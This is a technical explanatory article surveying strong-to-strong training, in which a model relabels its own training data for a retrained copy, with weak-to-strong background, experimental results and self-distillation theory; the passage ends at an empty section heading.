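# Strong-to-strong training: what happens when a model relabels its own training data and a fresh copy is retrained

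## What is strong-to-strong training?

Strong-to-strong training is a way to get a better machine-learning model from imperfectly labelled data. A researcher trains a capable model on labels that contain mistakes, then uses it to predict a new label for every example in the same training set. The researcher then trains a fresh copy of the original model on the predicted labels instead of the old ones. If the new labels contain fewer mistakes, the second copy may be better than the first, and the researcher can repeat the process.

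The interpretability team at EleutherAI, an AI research group, tried the procedure as a variation on an earlier experiment, weak-to-strong training. Most of the vocabulary comes from that experiment.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

A common way to steer a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* what happens when they can't. If a model far more capable than any person wrote a million lines of intricate code, human raters could not reliably judge whether the code did what the user wanted or was safe to run. Some of their ratings would be wrong, and the model would train on those too.

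Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had no such model to experiment on, so they put a small model in the human's place. Their weak supervisor is a small pretrained language model that they fine-tune (train further, on one task) with true labels. On language tasks, they fine-tune the supervisor on half of the data and have it label the other half, so it never labels an example it has trained on. The strong student is a larger pretrained model, which they fine-tune on the supervisor's labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. This copy is the strong ceiling, which represents what the large model could do with perfect supervision.

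Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the ceiling 90% and the student 75%. The student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, so its PGR is 0.5. A student that reproduced the supervisor's answers exactly would score 0, one that matched the ceiling would score 1, and one that was less accurate than its supervisor would score below 0.

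These terms are now standard, and the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines them in the same way. When the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model is narrow, a small difference in accuracy between two training runs can look like a large gain or loss in PGR. In a comparison from *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a supervisor with 1.8 billion parameters reached 83.80% accuracy and a ceiling model with 14 billion reached 93.40%. The gap is 9.6 points, so one point of accuracy changes PGR by about 0.10, and it would change PGR more if the gap were narrower.

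In the original experiments, which Burns and colleagues ran on models from the GPT-4 family, students almost always beat their supervisors, but the margin depended heavily on the task. Across 22 language classification datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a model of roughly GPT-2's level supervised it. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size. On reward modelling, where the model predicts which of several replies a human rater would prefer, PGR was usually around 0.1.

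Those results are from 2023, and later methods have done much better on some tasks. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, score each weak label for reliability and train only on the labels that pass. They report that their students match, and sometimes surpass, students trained on true labels.

### Salience

It is odd that the student beats its supervisor, because training pushes it to agree with the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* points out that with unlimited data, simple fine-tuning should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero.

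Burns and colleagues' explanation is that the strong model already has most of what it needs from pretraining, so the weak labels only have to indicate which task the researcher wants. A task is salient to a pretrained model when the model can pick it up with little or no training. If the true task is salient and the supervisor's mistakes are not, brief training will bring out mostly the true task.

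Some of their measurements fit this account. Larger students reproduced fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, although a larger model has more capacity to reproduce them. Training on flawed labels also made the correct answer easier to extract with a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations as input. A probe fitted with true labels averaged 72% accuracy on the original pretrained model and 78% on a model first fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%.

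This is suggestive, but it doesn't precisely define salience. The paper lists finding a good definition as an open question, and without an independent measure there is a risk of calling a task salient simply because the model learned it.

EleutherAI makes the idea more precise by comparing salience to a Bayesian prior, the weight a hypothesis carries before any data comes in. The supervisor's rough heuristics produced the weak labels, so the labels are better evidence for those heuristics than for the truth. The pretrained student, however, starts with a prior that favours the truth. On this reading, the prior dominates early in training, but the evidence can overwhelm it if training goes on long enough. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports this with theoretical work, concluding that the strong model should avoid excessive training because it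 will otherwise overfit to the weak supervision. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its framework, training on weak labels does not yield a consistent estimator, meaning one that approaches the true function as the data grows.

Salience could also work against the researcher, because a future model that has read a great deal of human writing may predict human mistakes very easily, which would make them salient too. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their students had probably seen many of the test tasks in some form during pretraining. Both points suggest that the setup makes the method look better than it is.

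### The procedure

Strong-to-strong training starts with the trained student that the weak-to-strong experiment produces. We write θ₀ for the weights of the pretrained strong model before any training on the task, and x₁ … xₙ for the training inputs.

1. Train: fine-tune a copy of θ₀ on the inputs with the weak supervisor's labels. The result is the first student, f₁.
2. Relabel: run f₁ on the same inputs and record its predictions, f₁(x₁) … f₁(xₙ).
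3. Restart: set f₁ aside and load θ₀ again.
4. Retrain: fine-tune this fresh copy on the inputs with the labels from step 2. The result is f₂.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the newest student in place of f₁.

Steps 2 to 4 make up one round. If f₀ stands for the weak supervisor, a single line covers every student in the sequence:

fₖ₊₁ = Train(θ₀; (x₁, fₖ(x₁)), …, (xₙ, fₖ(xₙ)))

That line contains no true labels. The weak supervisor's labels train only f₁, so its judgement can affect later models only through the students' predictions.

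The researcher hopes that relabeling will correct some of the weak supervisor's mistakes. For example, the supervisor might give a correct answer to a science question a probability of 0.4, which rates it as more likely wrong than right. The student trains on that label, but it also trains on thousands of others, most of them right, and it already learned some science in pretraining. After training, it might give the answer 0.7. The fresh copy in the next round then trains on 0.7 instead of 0.4, so the data contains one fewer mistake.

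The student could equally replace a correct label with a wrong one. EleutherAI therefore says that the student can improve its own training data if its PGR is positive *on the training set*. Researchers normally measure PGR on separate test questions, where it can differ. A student that had memorised every weak label would reproduce them all, and the round would change nothing.

### Where the idea comes from

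The general practice of training a model on labels that it or its predecessor predicted is called self-training, and it is about sixty years old. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a machine that learns to detect an unknown pattern. If a teacher tells the machine when the pattern is present, it converges to the optimal detector. Scudder showed that a machine that learns from its own output instead does not converge to the optimum, though in any practical case it performs almost as well.

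In *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (1995), Yarowsky used a method much closer to the modern loop to train a program to tell apart the senses of ambiguous words. For "plant" he had 7,538 sentences. He labelled the ones containing "life" as the living kind and the ones containing "manufacturing" as the factory kind, which covered about 2% of them. He then trained a classifier on those sentences, used it to label the whole collection, kept the labels above a confidence threshold, and trained a new classifier on the enlarged set. With well-chosen starting clues, the method averaged 95.5% accuracy over twelve words, compared with 96.1% for a program trained on hand-labelled data.

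Yarowsky reported that later rounds typically undid early mistakes, because a sentence kept its label only while the classifier stayed confident in it. But a strong clue could become entrenched as a sign of the wrong sense, so he randomly varied the confidence threshold to dislodge such clues.

Neural network researchers adopted the practice under the name "pseudo-labels". In *Pseudo-Label* (2013), Lee trained a network on labelled and unlabelled data together, treating the network's most probable class for each unlabelled example as its true label.

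The closest precursor is self-distillation, a method from image recognition in which a student network learns from a teacher with the same architecture, usually from the teacher's probabilities for all classes. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained a network, then trained an identical one from new random weights to match the first network's outputs on the same images. The students tended to beat their teachers. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes, one network's test error fell from 17.69% for the teacher to 16.62%, 16.44% and 16.72% over three generations of students. Most of the gain came in the first generation, and error rose slightly in the third. Across architectures, the researchers describe the improvements as inconsistent and soon saturating.

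Two differences limit how far results from these born-again networks apply to strong-to-strong training. Their first teacher learned from true labels, so the students had no weaker supervisor's mistakes to correct. Each student also started from random weights, whereas a strong student starts from pretraining, which could let it become more accurate than its labels.

### Choices within the loop

Several details of the procedure are open, and experiments that share its outline can differ on all of them.

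Training setups differ in whether the student relabels the inputs it trained on or labels new ones. EleutherAI's version of strong-to-strong training reuses the same inputs. This needs no extra data, but the student has already seen an answer for each input and may partly remember it, whereas it has no old label to repeat on new inputs.

Labels can also be soft or hard. A soft label is the predicted probability, such as 0.7, and a hard label is the class that results from applying a threshold to it, here "correct". Hard labels discard the model's uncertainty, so 0.51 and 0.99 become the same label. Lee describes training on hard pseudo-labels as equivalent in effect to entropy regularisation, which rewards confident predictions. This helps when those predictions are right. Soft labels preserve the uncertainty, and the next student can still predict a different class.

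Step 3 restarts from θ₀ rather than continuing to train f₁ on its own predictions. The weights of f₁ retain whatever it learned from the supervisor's mistakes, including tendencies that would show up only on other inputs. Restarting removes all of this, except where it affected the new labels.

Finally, a researcher can keep the original labels in the training mix or drop them. Furlanello and colleagues tried both. On CIFAR-100, their students did better when trained only on the teacher's outputs. The smallest DenseNet, a type of image network, had an error of 16.95% without the original labels and 17.68% with them. In their language-modelling experiments, the method worked only when the original labels stayed in. They suggest that dropping the labels lost little in the image experiments because the teachers had usually fitted them perfectly, whereas the language models were far from doing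 so. Their original labels were true, but in strong-to-strong training the original labels come from the weak supervisor. Keeping them preserves the supervisor's mistakes as well as any correct information the student failed to absorb.

### Bootstrapping through larger models

Burns and colleagues tested a different chain, called bootstrapping, that is easy to confuse with this one. A small model labels data for a slightly larger model, which labels data for a still larger one, up to the largest. They used two intermediate sizes and drew a new set of 50,000 chess puzzles for each step. Bootstrapping improved PGR on chess, most of all for the largest students. Chess was the task on which PGR was high across small gaps in model size and low across large ones, so there was a clear reason to expect several small steps to work better than one large step. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping produced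 small gains on language tasks and none on reward modelling.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also reuse each trained student as the next teacher, keeping only the labels that pass their reliability filter, and report that the gains compound.

In both chains, each step adds a more capable student, unseen puzzles or a filter on the labels, none of which the previous model supplied. Plain strong-to-strong training keeps the model, its starting weights and the inputs fixed. Apart from the randomness of training, only the labels change between rounds, so any lasting improvement has to come from them.

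## What happened when strong students relabelled their own data?

There are few direct tests of strong-to-strong training, and their results are mostly disappointing. EleutherAI ran the plain version for two rounds and saw no consistent improvement. Another team ran one round of a very similar procedure, and its students got worse. A third team reported large gains from a related loop, but that loop mainly changes the examples in the model's prompt rather than the model itself.

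### Two rounds with Llama 3 8B

The weak supervisor in EleutherAI's experiment was Qwen1.5 0.5B, an Alibaba language model with half a billion parameters. The strong student was Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters. Both came out in 2024 and are small by current standards.

The researchers used 25 datasets. These included the 22 language datasets from the original weak-to-strong experiments, one of which (science questions) they used both with and without a supporting passage, and two more that they added. On three sets of moral-judgement questions and one set of science questions, every model scored almost perfectly, including the weak supervisor, so there was no gap to recover. On each of the other 21, the ordinary student beat its supervisor.

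Each dataset was split into four parts. The first has true labels and trains the supervisor. The supervisor then labels the second part, which trains the student, and the third, which determines when the student's training stops. The fourth has true labels and is the test set. Training ran for up to three passes through the data and used LoRA, a method that keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, which limits how far training can change the model.

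Performance here means ROC AUC rather than accuracy. ROC AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random example whose true answer is "yes" than to a random one whose true answer is "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so a round of relabelling raises ROC AUC only if the new student ranks some examples better than the old one did. A new student that was more certain of everything but ranked the examples in the same order would get the same ROC AUC as the old one.

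After training the first student, the researchers ran two rounds of relabelling on the second part of the data. They report that performance "does not consistently improve relative to the original student". This allows for gains on some datasets and losses on others, so it is a weaker claim than saying that relabelling does harm. The researchers chart PGR by dataset but give no average, count of rises and falls, or significance test in the accompanying text.

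In a different comparison from the same post, a modified loss function beat the standard one on 16 of the 21 datasets, but a one-sided paired t-test still gave p = 0.135. A small average gain from relabelling could easily have been lost in the same noise, but the experiment is evidence against a large gain on most tasks.

This setup may also have left little room for relabelling to help. Training a fresh copy was meant to reduce imitation of the supervisor's mistakes, but several other parts of the training already discouraged it. LoRA limited how the student's weights could change, and early stopping shortened its training. The default loss averaged each label equally with the student's own current yes-or-no answer, so even the first student was learning partly from itself. Relabelling might add more to a baseline without these measures.

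Early stopping raises another problem. The researchers describe relabelling the data used to train the student, but not the data used to decide when to stop training. If the latter kept its old labels, each new student's training stopped where it agreed best with the weak supervisor, including the supervisor's mistakes. A student that no longer made some of those mistakes would have looked worse by this standard.

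### Relabelling with a probe

EleutherAI also tried relabelling the data with a probe. The researchers ran the training inputs through the pretrained Llama model, before fine-tuning, and recorded its activations at layer 16 of 32. They fitted the probe, a simple classifier, to predict the weak labels from those activations. They then used it to relabel the same inputs and trained the strong student on the new labels.

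The experiments used two kinds of classifier. Logistic regression, here with a penalty on large weights, computes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a probability. K-nearest neighbours finds the 50 training inputs with the most similar activations and averages their weak labels. A single wrong label barely changes that average, but if the supervisor mislabels a whole cluster of similar inputs, most of the neighbours' labels are wrong and the average is wrong too. This method should therefore work well against random label errors but badly against systematic ones.

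Both probes performed poorly compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training. They occasionally beat the ordinary student but did badly on many datasets, and a few PGRs were too low to fit on the chart. Using the probes to make the final predictions directly did not help, nor did using them to filter out the 10% of examples where the probe disagreed most with the weak label.

The researchers then tried other settings, but none was clearly better. Averaging over more than 50 neighbours gradually helped on some datasets but steadily hurt on most. Activations from middle layers worked a little better than those from early or late layers.

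An earlier result from Burns and colleagues suggests why the probes did so badly. Even with true labels, their probe on an untuned model was ten points less accurate than full fine-tuning. A probe trained on weak labels would probably do worse still, so the probe's labels in EleutherAI's experiment may well have been less accurate than the student's own. The failure of probe relabelling is therefore only weak evidence about relabelling by a trained student.

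EleutherAI's researchers suggest that all these negative results may occur because ordinary weak-to-strong training already draws out nearly all of the strong model's relevant knowledge, leaving little for relabelling to add. The strong ceiling can still be higher, since a model trained on true labels may learn something new from them.

This is plausible for these models and tasks, but the evidence is indirect. Several methods failed, and each could have failed for its own reasons. It also doesn't seem to hold everywhere. Uzunoğlu and colleagues (2026) found that students trained on a reliable subset of the weak labels could match students trained on true labels, so ordinary training on all the weak labels had not reached the performance those labels allowed. EleutherAI itself warns that its negative results may not carry over to larger models.

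### When relabelling made the student worse

Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025), in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, ran one round of relabelling on a wider range of tasks. They used Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 1.8, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and each of the three smaller models supervised the next size up. Each student learned eight tasks at once, including school mathematics, fact-checking, reasoning about time and turning commands into sequences of actions.

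Their labels differed in kind from EleutherAI's. Each model wrote out an answer by always choosing the most probable next word, so a label was a single piece of text, in effect a hard label. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the reference.

The first test was whether the student's labels were better than the supervisor's. Each trained student relabelled the data it had learned from, and both sets of labels were compared with the true ones. Student and supervisor agreed on most examples. Where they disagreed and one of them was right, the student was right more often. The student had therefore improved its own training data, which meets EleutherAI's condition for relabelling.

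The researchers then trained a second version of the strong model on the improved, relabelled data, and it gave fewer correct answers than the first. They also trained students on a mixture of the two sets of labels. These students did better than those trained on the relabelled data alone, but did not beat those trained on the weak supervisor's labels. The researchers show these differences in charts but don't state their size in the text. They also don't say whether the second version restarted from the pretrained weights, although the phrase "second version" suggests that it did.

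It is strange that more accurate labels produced a worse student, especially since another of their experiments found that fewer mistakes helped when all the labels came from the same source. They removed every incorrect answer from the weak supervisor's data, then put the incorrect answers back in growing proportions. Students did best on the fully clean data.

Zhou and colleagues blame the strong model's overconfidence in what it has already learned. In their account, training on its own answers increases that overconfidence, and its predictions collapse into a narrow range. The weak supervisor's answers are more varied relative to the strong model's predictions, so the strong model learns more from them.

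The evidence for overconfidence is weak, though. It consists mainly of examples that the supervisor got right and the student got wrong. Any two models that make different mistakes will produce some examples like that, whether or not either is overconfident. The researchers infer overconfidence without directly comparing the student's confidence with its accuracy.

A simpler possibility, which requires no claim about confidence, is that a copy of the strong model very easily learns the mistakes left in the relabelled data because the same model made them. The supervisor's mistakes are more numerous but may be harder for the student to learn. The student's performance would then depend on how many mistakes it learns rather than how many the data contains.

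### Using the student's labels to choose data

Zhou and colleagues propose a remedy in which the student still relabels the data, but the final model never trains on the new labels.

1. Train a strong student on the weak supervisor's answers and have it relabel the data.
2. Separate the examples on which student and supervisor agree from those on which they disagree.
3. Train a reward model, which here is a classifier that judges whether an answer is worth keeping. It starts from the same pretrained model as the student. Its positive examples are the answers on which both models agree, and its negative examples are the student's answers where they disagree.
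4. Run the reward model over the weak supervisor's answers and keep the ones it accepts.
5. Train the strong model on all of the weak supervisor's answers, then train it further on the ones that passed.

If R(x) is the score that the reward model gives to an answered example x, step 3 looks for the R that maximises

average of R(x) over the agreed answers − average of R(x) over the student's disputed answers

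The second term is surprising because the student is right more often than the supervisor where the two disagree, so many of the negative examples are correct answers. The researchers accept this because they want data that differs from what the student would write anyway. Their stated goal is to find an accurate subset of the weak labels whose distribution is far from that of the student's labels.

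The method also assumes that agreement between student and supervisor is a sign of accuracy. An appendix contains a proof that the selected data will be more accurate, but the proof starts from that assumption. The two can agree on a wrong answer, and because the student learned from the supervisor, its agreement isn't independent confirmation.

The answers that passed selection were more accurate on average than either the supervisor's full set or the student's. With the smallest supervisor, ordinary weak-to-strong training recovered about 30% of the performance gap and the new method about 50%. Skipping the first stage of step 5 and training only on the selected answers gave worse results. With a 7-billion-parameter student the advantage mostly disappeared, which the researchers attribute to how well that student already did. With larger pairs, up to a 32-billion-parameter supervisor and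 a 72-billion-parameter student, the method still beat ordinary training and recovered more than 30% of the gap.

On these tasks, at least, ordinary training hadn't elicited everything the strong model could do, although EleutherAI has suggested that it may already elicit nearly everything. The reward model had no true labels to learn from, yet it helped the smaller students recover a good deal more of the gap.

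### Relabelling without retraining

*Zero-to-Strong Generalization* (Liu, Chao and colleagues, 2024) removed the weak supervisor. Its loop uses in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt. Each round changes those examples but not the model's weights.

For a classification task, the researchers put 4, 8 or 16 examples in the prompt and give them random labels. The model then labels the whole training set and assigns a probability to each answer. The researchers use the answers with the highest probabilities, balanced across the classes, as the examples in the next prompt, and the model relabels the whole set.

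For math problems, the first examples contain faulty reasoning instead of random labels. The model tries each problem ten times with some randomness, and its confidence is the share of tries that give the most common answer.

The experiments used Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, a model of similar size, on 17 ordinary classification tasks. The measure was macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class, then averages across classes so that rare ones count as much as common ones. With four examples in the prompt, Llama averaged 42.7% with random labels, 53.3% with true labels and 57.5% after the relabelling loop. On two harder tasks, one with 28 classes and one with 77, the corresponding figures were 4.5%, 21.0% and 24.6%.

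The loop used no true labels and still beat prompts that did, but those prompts are a less demanding comparison than the strong ceiling. They held only a few examples, which the researchers drew from the training set at random or evenly by class, whereas the loop searched the whole training set for its examples. Liu and colleagues suspect that this selection explains the advantage. With 16 examples, the advantage nearly disappeared on the 17 ordinary tasks. Llama scored 61.4% after the loop and 61.1% with true labels, while Mistral scored slightly lower after the loop. On the mathematics tasks, Llama did better after the loop than with true examples (64.2% against 62.2%) and Mistral did worse (49.0% against 53.4%).

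The most informative results come from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Liu and colleagues started the loop from eight different sets of faulty examples and recorded Llama's accuracy after every round. Here are four of the eight, with an average calculated from their figures for the seven sets that worked:

| Examples in the first prompt | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
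|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reasoning | 48.8% | 51.6% | 54.5% | 50.7% | 51.9% |
| Wrong reasoning and wrong answers | 38.1% | 46.0% | 51.4% | 51.0% | 50.9% |
| Reasoning steps out of order | 25.9% | 46.7% | 51.0% | 46.6% | 51.8% |
| Reasoning unrelated to the question | 3.9% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| Average of the seven sets that worked | 35.8% | 49.3% | 51.9% | 50.9% | 51.7% |

For comparison, Llama scored 44.3% with no examples and 55.0% with true ones.

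On average, the first round added more than 13 points, the second fewer than 3, and the third and fourth nothing. A score on 1,319 test questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so changes of a point or two could easily be chance. Scores for the seven sets started between 25.9% and 48.8% and were all between 50.3% and 53.8% after four rounds, so the quality of the first examples made little difference to the final scores.

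The exception is the set with unrelated reasoning. Llama could solve 44.3% of the problems without help, but when it started from this set it stayed below 4% for all four rounds. Presumably it wrote answers in the same broken style as its examples, and the most confident of these became the examples for the next round. The loop had no outside information to correct this.

Liu and colleagues then extended the loop to nine rounds on GSM8K and the 28-class emotion-classification task. Performance eventually stopped improving. They argue that once the loop has found the best examples, further rounds add nothing, but their measurements fit this explanation poorly. On the emotion task, the model's confidence in the chosen examples rose steadily and then levelled off, while the accuracy of those examples fluctuated or even fell in later rounds. If the loop had settled on the best examples, their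 accuracy should have settled too. Confidence seems instead to have stopped being a useful guide to which examples were correct.

They also ran a smaller experiment that changed the weights, which is closer to strong-to-strong training. Llama labelled the data with random examples in its prompt, and the researchers discarded the less confident labels and fine-tuned the model on the rest. The fine-tuned model then relabelled the data without any examples, and the process repeated for four rounds. They report progressive improvement, and on the emotion task the fine-tuned model outperformed prompting with true examples. For each of that task's 28 emotions, they kept the most confident 1/28 of the data, so some sentences appeared more than once with different labels. They call these labels noisy but still useful.

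### Why the results differ

The main experiments differ in more than their results:

| | EleutherAI | Zhou and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the first labels | A much smaller model | The next smaller model | Random labels or faulty reasoning |
| Form of the labels | Probabilities | Written answers | Classes or written solutions |
| New labels that enter the next round | All | All | A few of the most confident |
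| What changes between rounds | The weights, from a fresh start | The weights | The examples in the prompt |
| Number of rounds | 2 | 1 | 4, and 9 on two tasks |
| Result | No consistent improvement | Worse than the first student | Large early gains, then a plateau |

The form of the labels might explain why Zhou and colleagues saw a decline where EleutherAI saw no consistent change. Written answers, like other hard labels, turn a slight preference for a wrong answer into a wrong label. But the two experiments also used different models, tasks, measures and stopping rules, and neither team varied only the form of the labels. Neither result seems to have a published replication on newer or larger models, although EleutherAI has released its code.

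The gains in *Zero-to-Strong Generalization* may depend more on the starting point than on its filter. On GSM8K, the loop added about 26 points when it started from shuffled reasoning and about 3 when it started from 48.8%. It stopped at roughly the same level each time and never passed the 55.0% that Llama reached with true examples. The filter probably helps too, since the two experiments that kept every new label found no dependable gain, and selecting data also helped in the work by Zhou and colleagues.

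A strong student in EleutherAI's experiment has already trained on thousands of mostly sensible labels before it relabels anything. If a similar limit applies to fine-tuning, that student starts close to where the prompting loop ends, so two more rounds probably wouldn't add much.

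## Why might a copy trained on its predecessor's labels do better?

The relabelling experiments were mostly disappointing, but there were good reasons to try them. The simplest is that relabelling limits the harm imitation can do. A student that imitates the weak supervisor perfectly ends up no better than the supervisor. If a fresh copy learns from the first student's labels instead, EleutherAI concludes that even with perfect imitation it "will do no worse than the first copy". The researchers hoped that it would imitate imperfectly, and so do better.

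### What the argument guarantees

The argument holds on the inputs that the first student relabelled. If f₂ gives the same answer as f₁ on all of them, it makes the same mistakes. The two models can still differ on new inputs, because they can agree on every training input for different reasons. Suppose every correct answer in the training set is longer than every incorrect one. The first student might judge the answers by their content, while the second copy reproduces the first student's labels by looking only at length. The second copy would then fail on long wrong answers. Such an extreme case is unlikely, since both copies start from the same pretrained weights and see the same inputs, but the argument doesn't rule it out.

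Imitation is also never quite exact in practice. If f₁ and f₂ disagree on a share δ of some set of inputs, their error rates on that set satisfy

error(f₁) − δ ≤ error(f₂) ≤ error(f₁) + δ

If the first student has an error rate of 15% and the second copy disagrees with it on 5% of inputs, the second copy's error rate could be anywhere from 10% to 20%. The "no worse" argument applies only when the two never disagree (δ = 0), and then the second copy is no better either. To expect an improvement, we need a reason why the disagreements would fall mostly on inputs the first student gets wrong.

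EleutherAI's condition for relabelling is that the first student has a positive PGR on the training set, which rules out a student that has only memorised the weak labels.

### Five similar items

Suppose the training items come in groups of five, there are two possible answers, and all five items in a group have the same true answer. The student can't tell the items in a group apart, so it gives all five the label that is more common among them.

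If the supervisor mislabels 20% of items at random, the student gets a group wrong only when at least three of its five labels are wrong. The probability of that is

10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ ≈ 0.058

Relabelling therefore cuts the label error from 20% to about 5.8%. The result is very different if the supervisor's mistakes fill whole groups, or if most of its labels are wrong:

| The supervisor's mistakes | Error in the weak labels | After one relabelling | After two |
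|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of items, at random | 20% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Every item in a fifth of the groups | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% of items, at random | 60% | 68.3% | 68.3% |

In the second row, the wrong labels are unanimous within their groups, so the student has no correct label nearby to learn from. In the third row, the wrong label is usually the majority, and the student spreads it to items that had been labeled correctly.

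Even in the first row, retraining gains nothing. The relabelled data has fewer than a third as many mistakes as the weak labels, so the student has satisfied EleutherAI's condition by improving its training data. But a copy trained on the relabelled data gives exactly the same answers as the first student, because every group is now unanimous and taking the majority again changes nothing.

### A student that half-remembers its labels

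For the second copy to beat the first, the first student must have left some work undone. One way this can happen is partial memorisation. Suppose that the student can now tell the items apart, and that its prediction for each is halfway between the item's own label and the average label of its group. Take a group whose true answer is 1, in which four items have the label 1 and one has the label 0. The group average is 0.8, so for the mislabelled item the first student predicts

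(0 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.4

This is still on the wrong side of one half. But if the next copy trains on the soft label 0.4, it predicts

(0.4 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.6

which is right. With 20% random errors across all groups, the first student's error on the training items is 20%, the second copy's is 11.9% and the third's is 5.8%, after which it stays put. The price is lower confidence on the items that had correct labels all along. In this group, their predictions fall from 0.9 to 0.85 in the second copy.

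The gain depends on soft labels. Rounding 0.4 to a hard label gives 0, which is the original mistake, so relabelling never begins to correct it. Measured by accuracy, the first student's performance gap recovered (PGR) on the training set is zero here, yet relabelling with probabilities still works. A positive PGR measured by accuracy therefore isn't strictly necessary.

The gain is also confined to the training items, because the extra rounds only undo the student's memorising of their labels. The student has no memorised label for a new item, so it predicts the group average, and its error on new items is 5.8% from the start.

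### Self-distillation as noise reduction

In *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, Das and Sanghavi (2023) analysed soft relabelling mathematically for two standard types of model. They call the model that produces the new labels the teacher and the one retrained on them the student.

Their first case is linear regression, where the labels are numbers and each one equals a linear function of the input plus random noise. The teacher fits the labels with a penalty λ on large weights. The analysis splits the problem into separate directions in the space of inputs. For a single direction, let θ be the true weight, γ² the variance of the label noise, and σ a measure of how strongly the training inputs vary along that direction. The penalty shrinks the teacher's estimate by a factor

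s = σ² / (σ² + λ)

which lies between 0 and 1. A student trained only on the teacher's predictions, with the same penalty, shrinks the estimate by s again. Their expected squared errors are

teacher: (1 − s)²θ² + s²γ²/σ²

student: (1 − s²)²θ² + s⁴γ²/σ²

The first term in each line is the squared bias, the error from shrinking the true weight along with the noise. The second is the variance, the error from noise left in the estimate. Retraining always raises the first and lowers the second. With σ = θ = 1 and s = 0.8, a noise variance of 1 gives the teacher an error of 0.68 and the student 0.54. A noise variance of 0.1 gives the teacher an error of 0.10 and the student 0.17. The student has the lower error only when the noise variance exceeds about 0.39.

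In a single direction, giving the teacher a larger penalty can have the same effect as retraining. Raising λ from 0.25 to 0.5625 in the example shrinks the estimate exactly as much. With several directions, retraining squares a different factor in each, which no single penalty can reproduce. Das and Sanghavi prove that self-distillation with the best mixture of old and new labels can beat the best penalty, for example when the true function depends most on the directions in which the data varies most. They also prove that for some problems the best penalty is just as good at every noise level. A researcher who sees a gain from relabelling should therefore check whether regularising the teacher more strongly would have given the same gain with less computation.

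Their second case, which is closer to the tasks in the weak-to-strong experiments, is a logistic regression with two equally common classes and a fraction p of the labels flipped at random. Below some value of p, the teacher already classifies everything correctly. Above a higher value, both models reproduce every flipped label. Between those values, the teacher reproduces every flipped label, but the student corrects them all. For one strength of the penalty, the proof covers flip rates between 37.5% and 46.1%, so at 40% the teacher would be 60% accurate and the student 100% accurate.

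As in the half-remembering example, the teacher's probability for an item with a flipped label moves towards the true label without crossing one half, and the student's crosses it. Hard labels would not help here, because the teacher's hard labels for these items are the flipped ones.

This result requires strong assumptions. The features of items from different classes must be orthogonal, with no overlap, and any two training items from the same class must be equally similar. The training set must also grow without limit, which lets the proof treat accuracy on the training items as accuracy in general, whereas the half-remembering example depended entirely on the difference between the two.

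Das and Sanghavi's experiments do measure accuracy on separate test images, and the gains there are smaller but real. They corrupted the labels of several image datasets and trained a classifier on top of a frozen, pretrained network. They then trained another on the first one's soft predictions alone. This table gives the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, when the corrupted labels were spread at random over all the other classes:

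| Share of labels corrupted | Caltech-256 | CIFAR-100 | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.04 | −0.23 | −0.37 |
| 10% | +2.51 | +0.63 | +0.10 |
| 30% | +6.14 | +1.34 | +0.47 |
| 50% | +8.54 | +2.11 | +1.12 |

With clean labels, retraining slightly hurt performance, as the regression formula predicts when there is no noise to remove. On all three datasets, the gain from retraining grew as the labels became noisier.

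The researchers also tried more realistic mistakes. On CIFAR-100, they replaced labels only with those of similar classes, so a trout might be labelled a shark but never a hamster. Retraining helped even more with these mistakes, by 4.19 points at 50% corruption. But the mislabelled trout were still chosen at random, so most of them have correctly labelled trout around them. A weak supervisor that confuses every trout of a certain colour with a shark would be a harder case.

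They found one further way to use the old labels, which is to push against them. The student's target can be written as

ξ × (teacher's prediction) + (1 − ξ) × (given label)

Setting ξ = 1 trains the student only on the teacher's predictions, and smaller values mix in the given labels. Values above 1 move the target past the teacher's prediction, away from the given label. For example, if the given label is 1 and the teacher predicts 0.6, ξ = 1.5 gives a target of 0.4. With half the labels corrupted, the best value was above 1 in all six reported combinations of dataset and network, although ξ = 1 did practically as well on Food-101 with one network. On Caltech-256 with one network, ξ = 1 gained 8.54 points and ξ = 1.5 gained 10.04. The reasoning is that if the teacher's prediction has moved away from the given label but is still partly influenced by it, the student's target should move further.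 This makes sense when the disagreements mostly come from wrong labels, but it would backfire when they come from the teacher's mistakes.

### Retraining on hard labels

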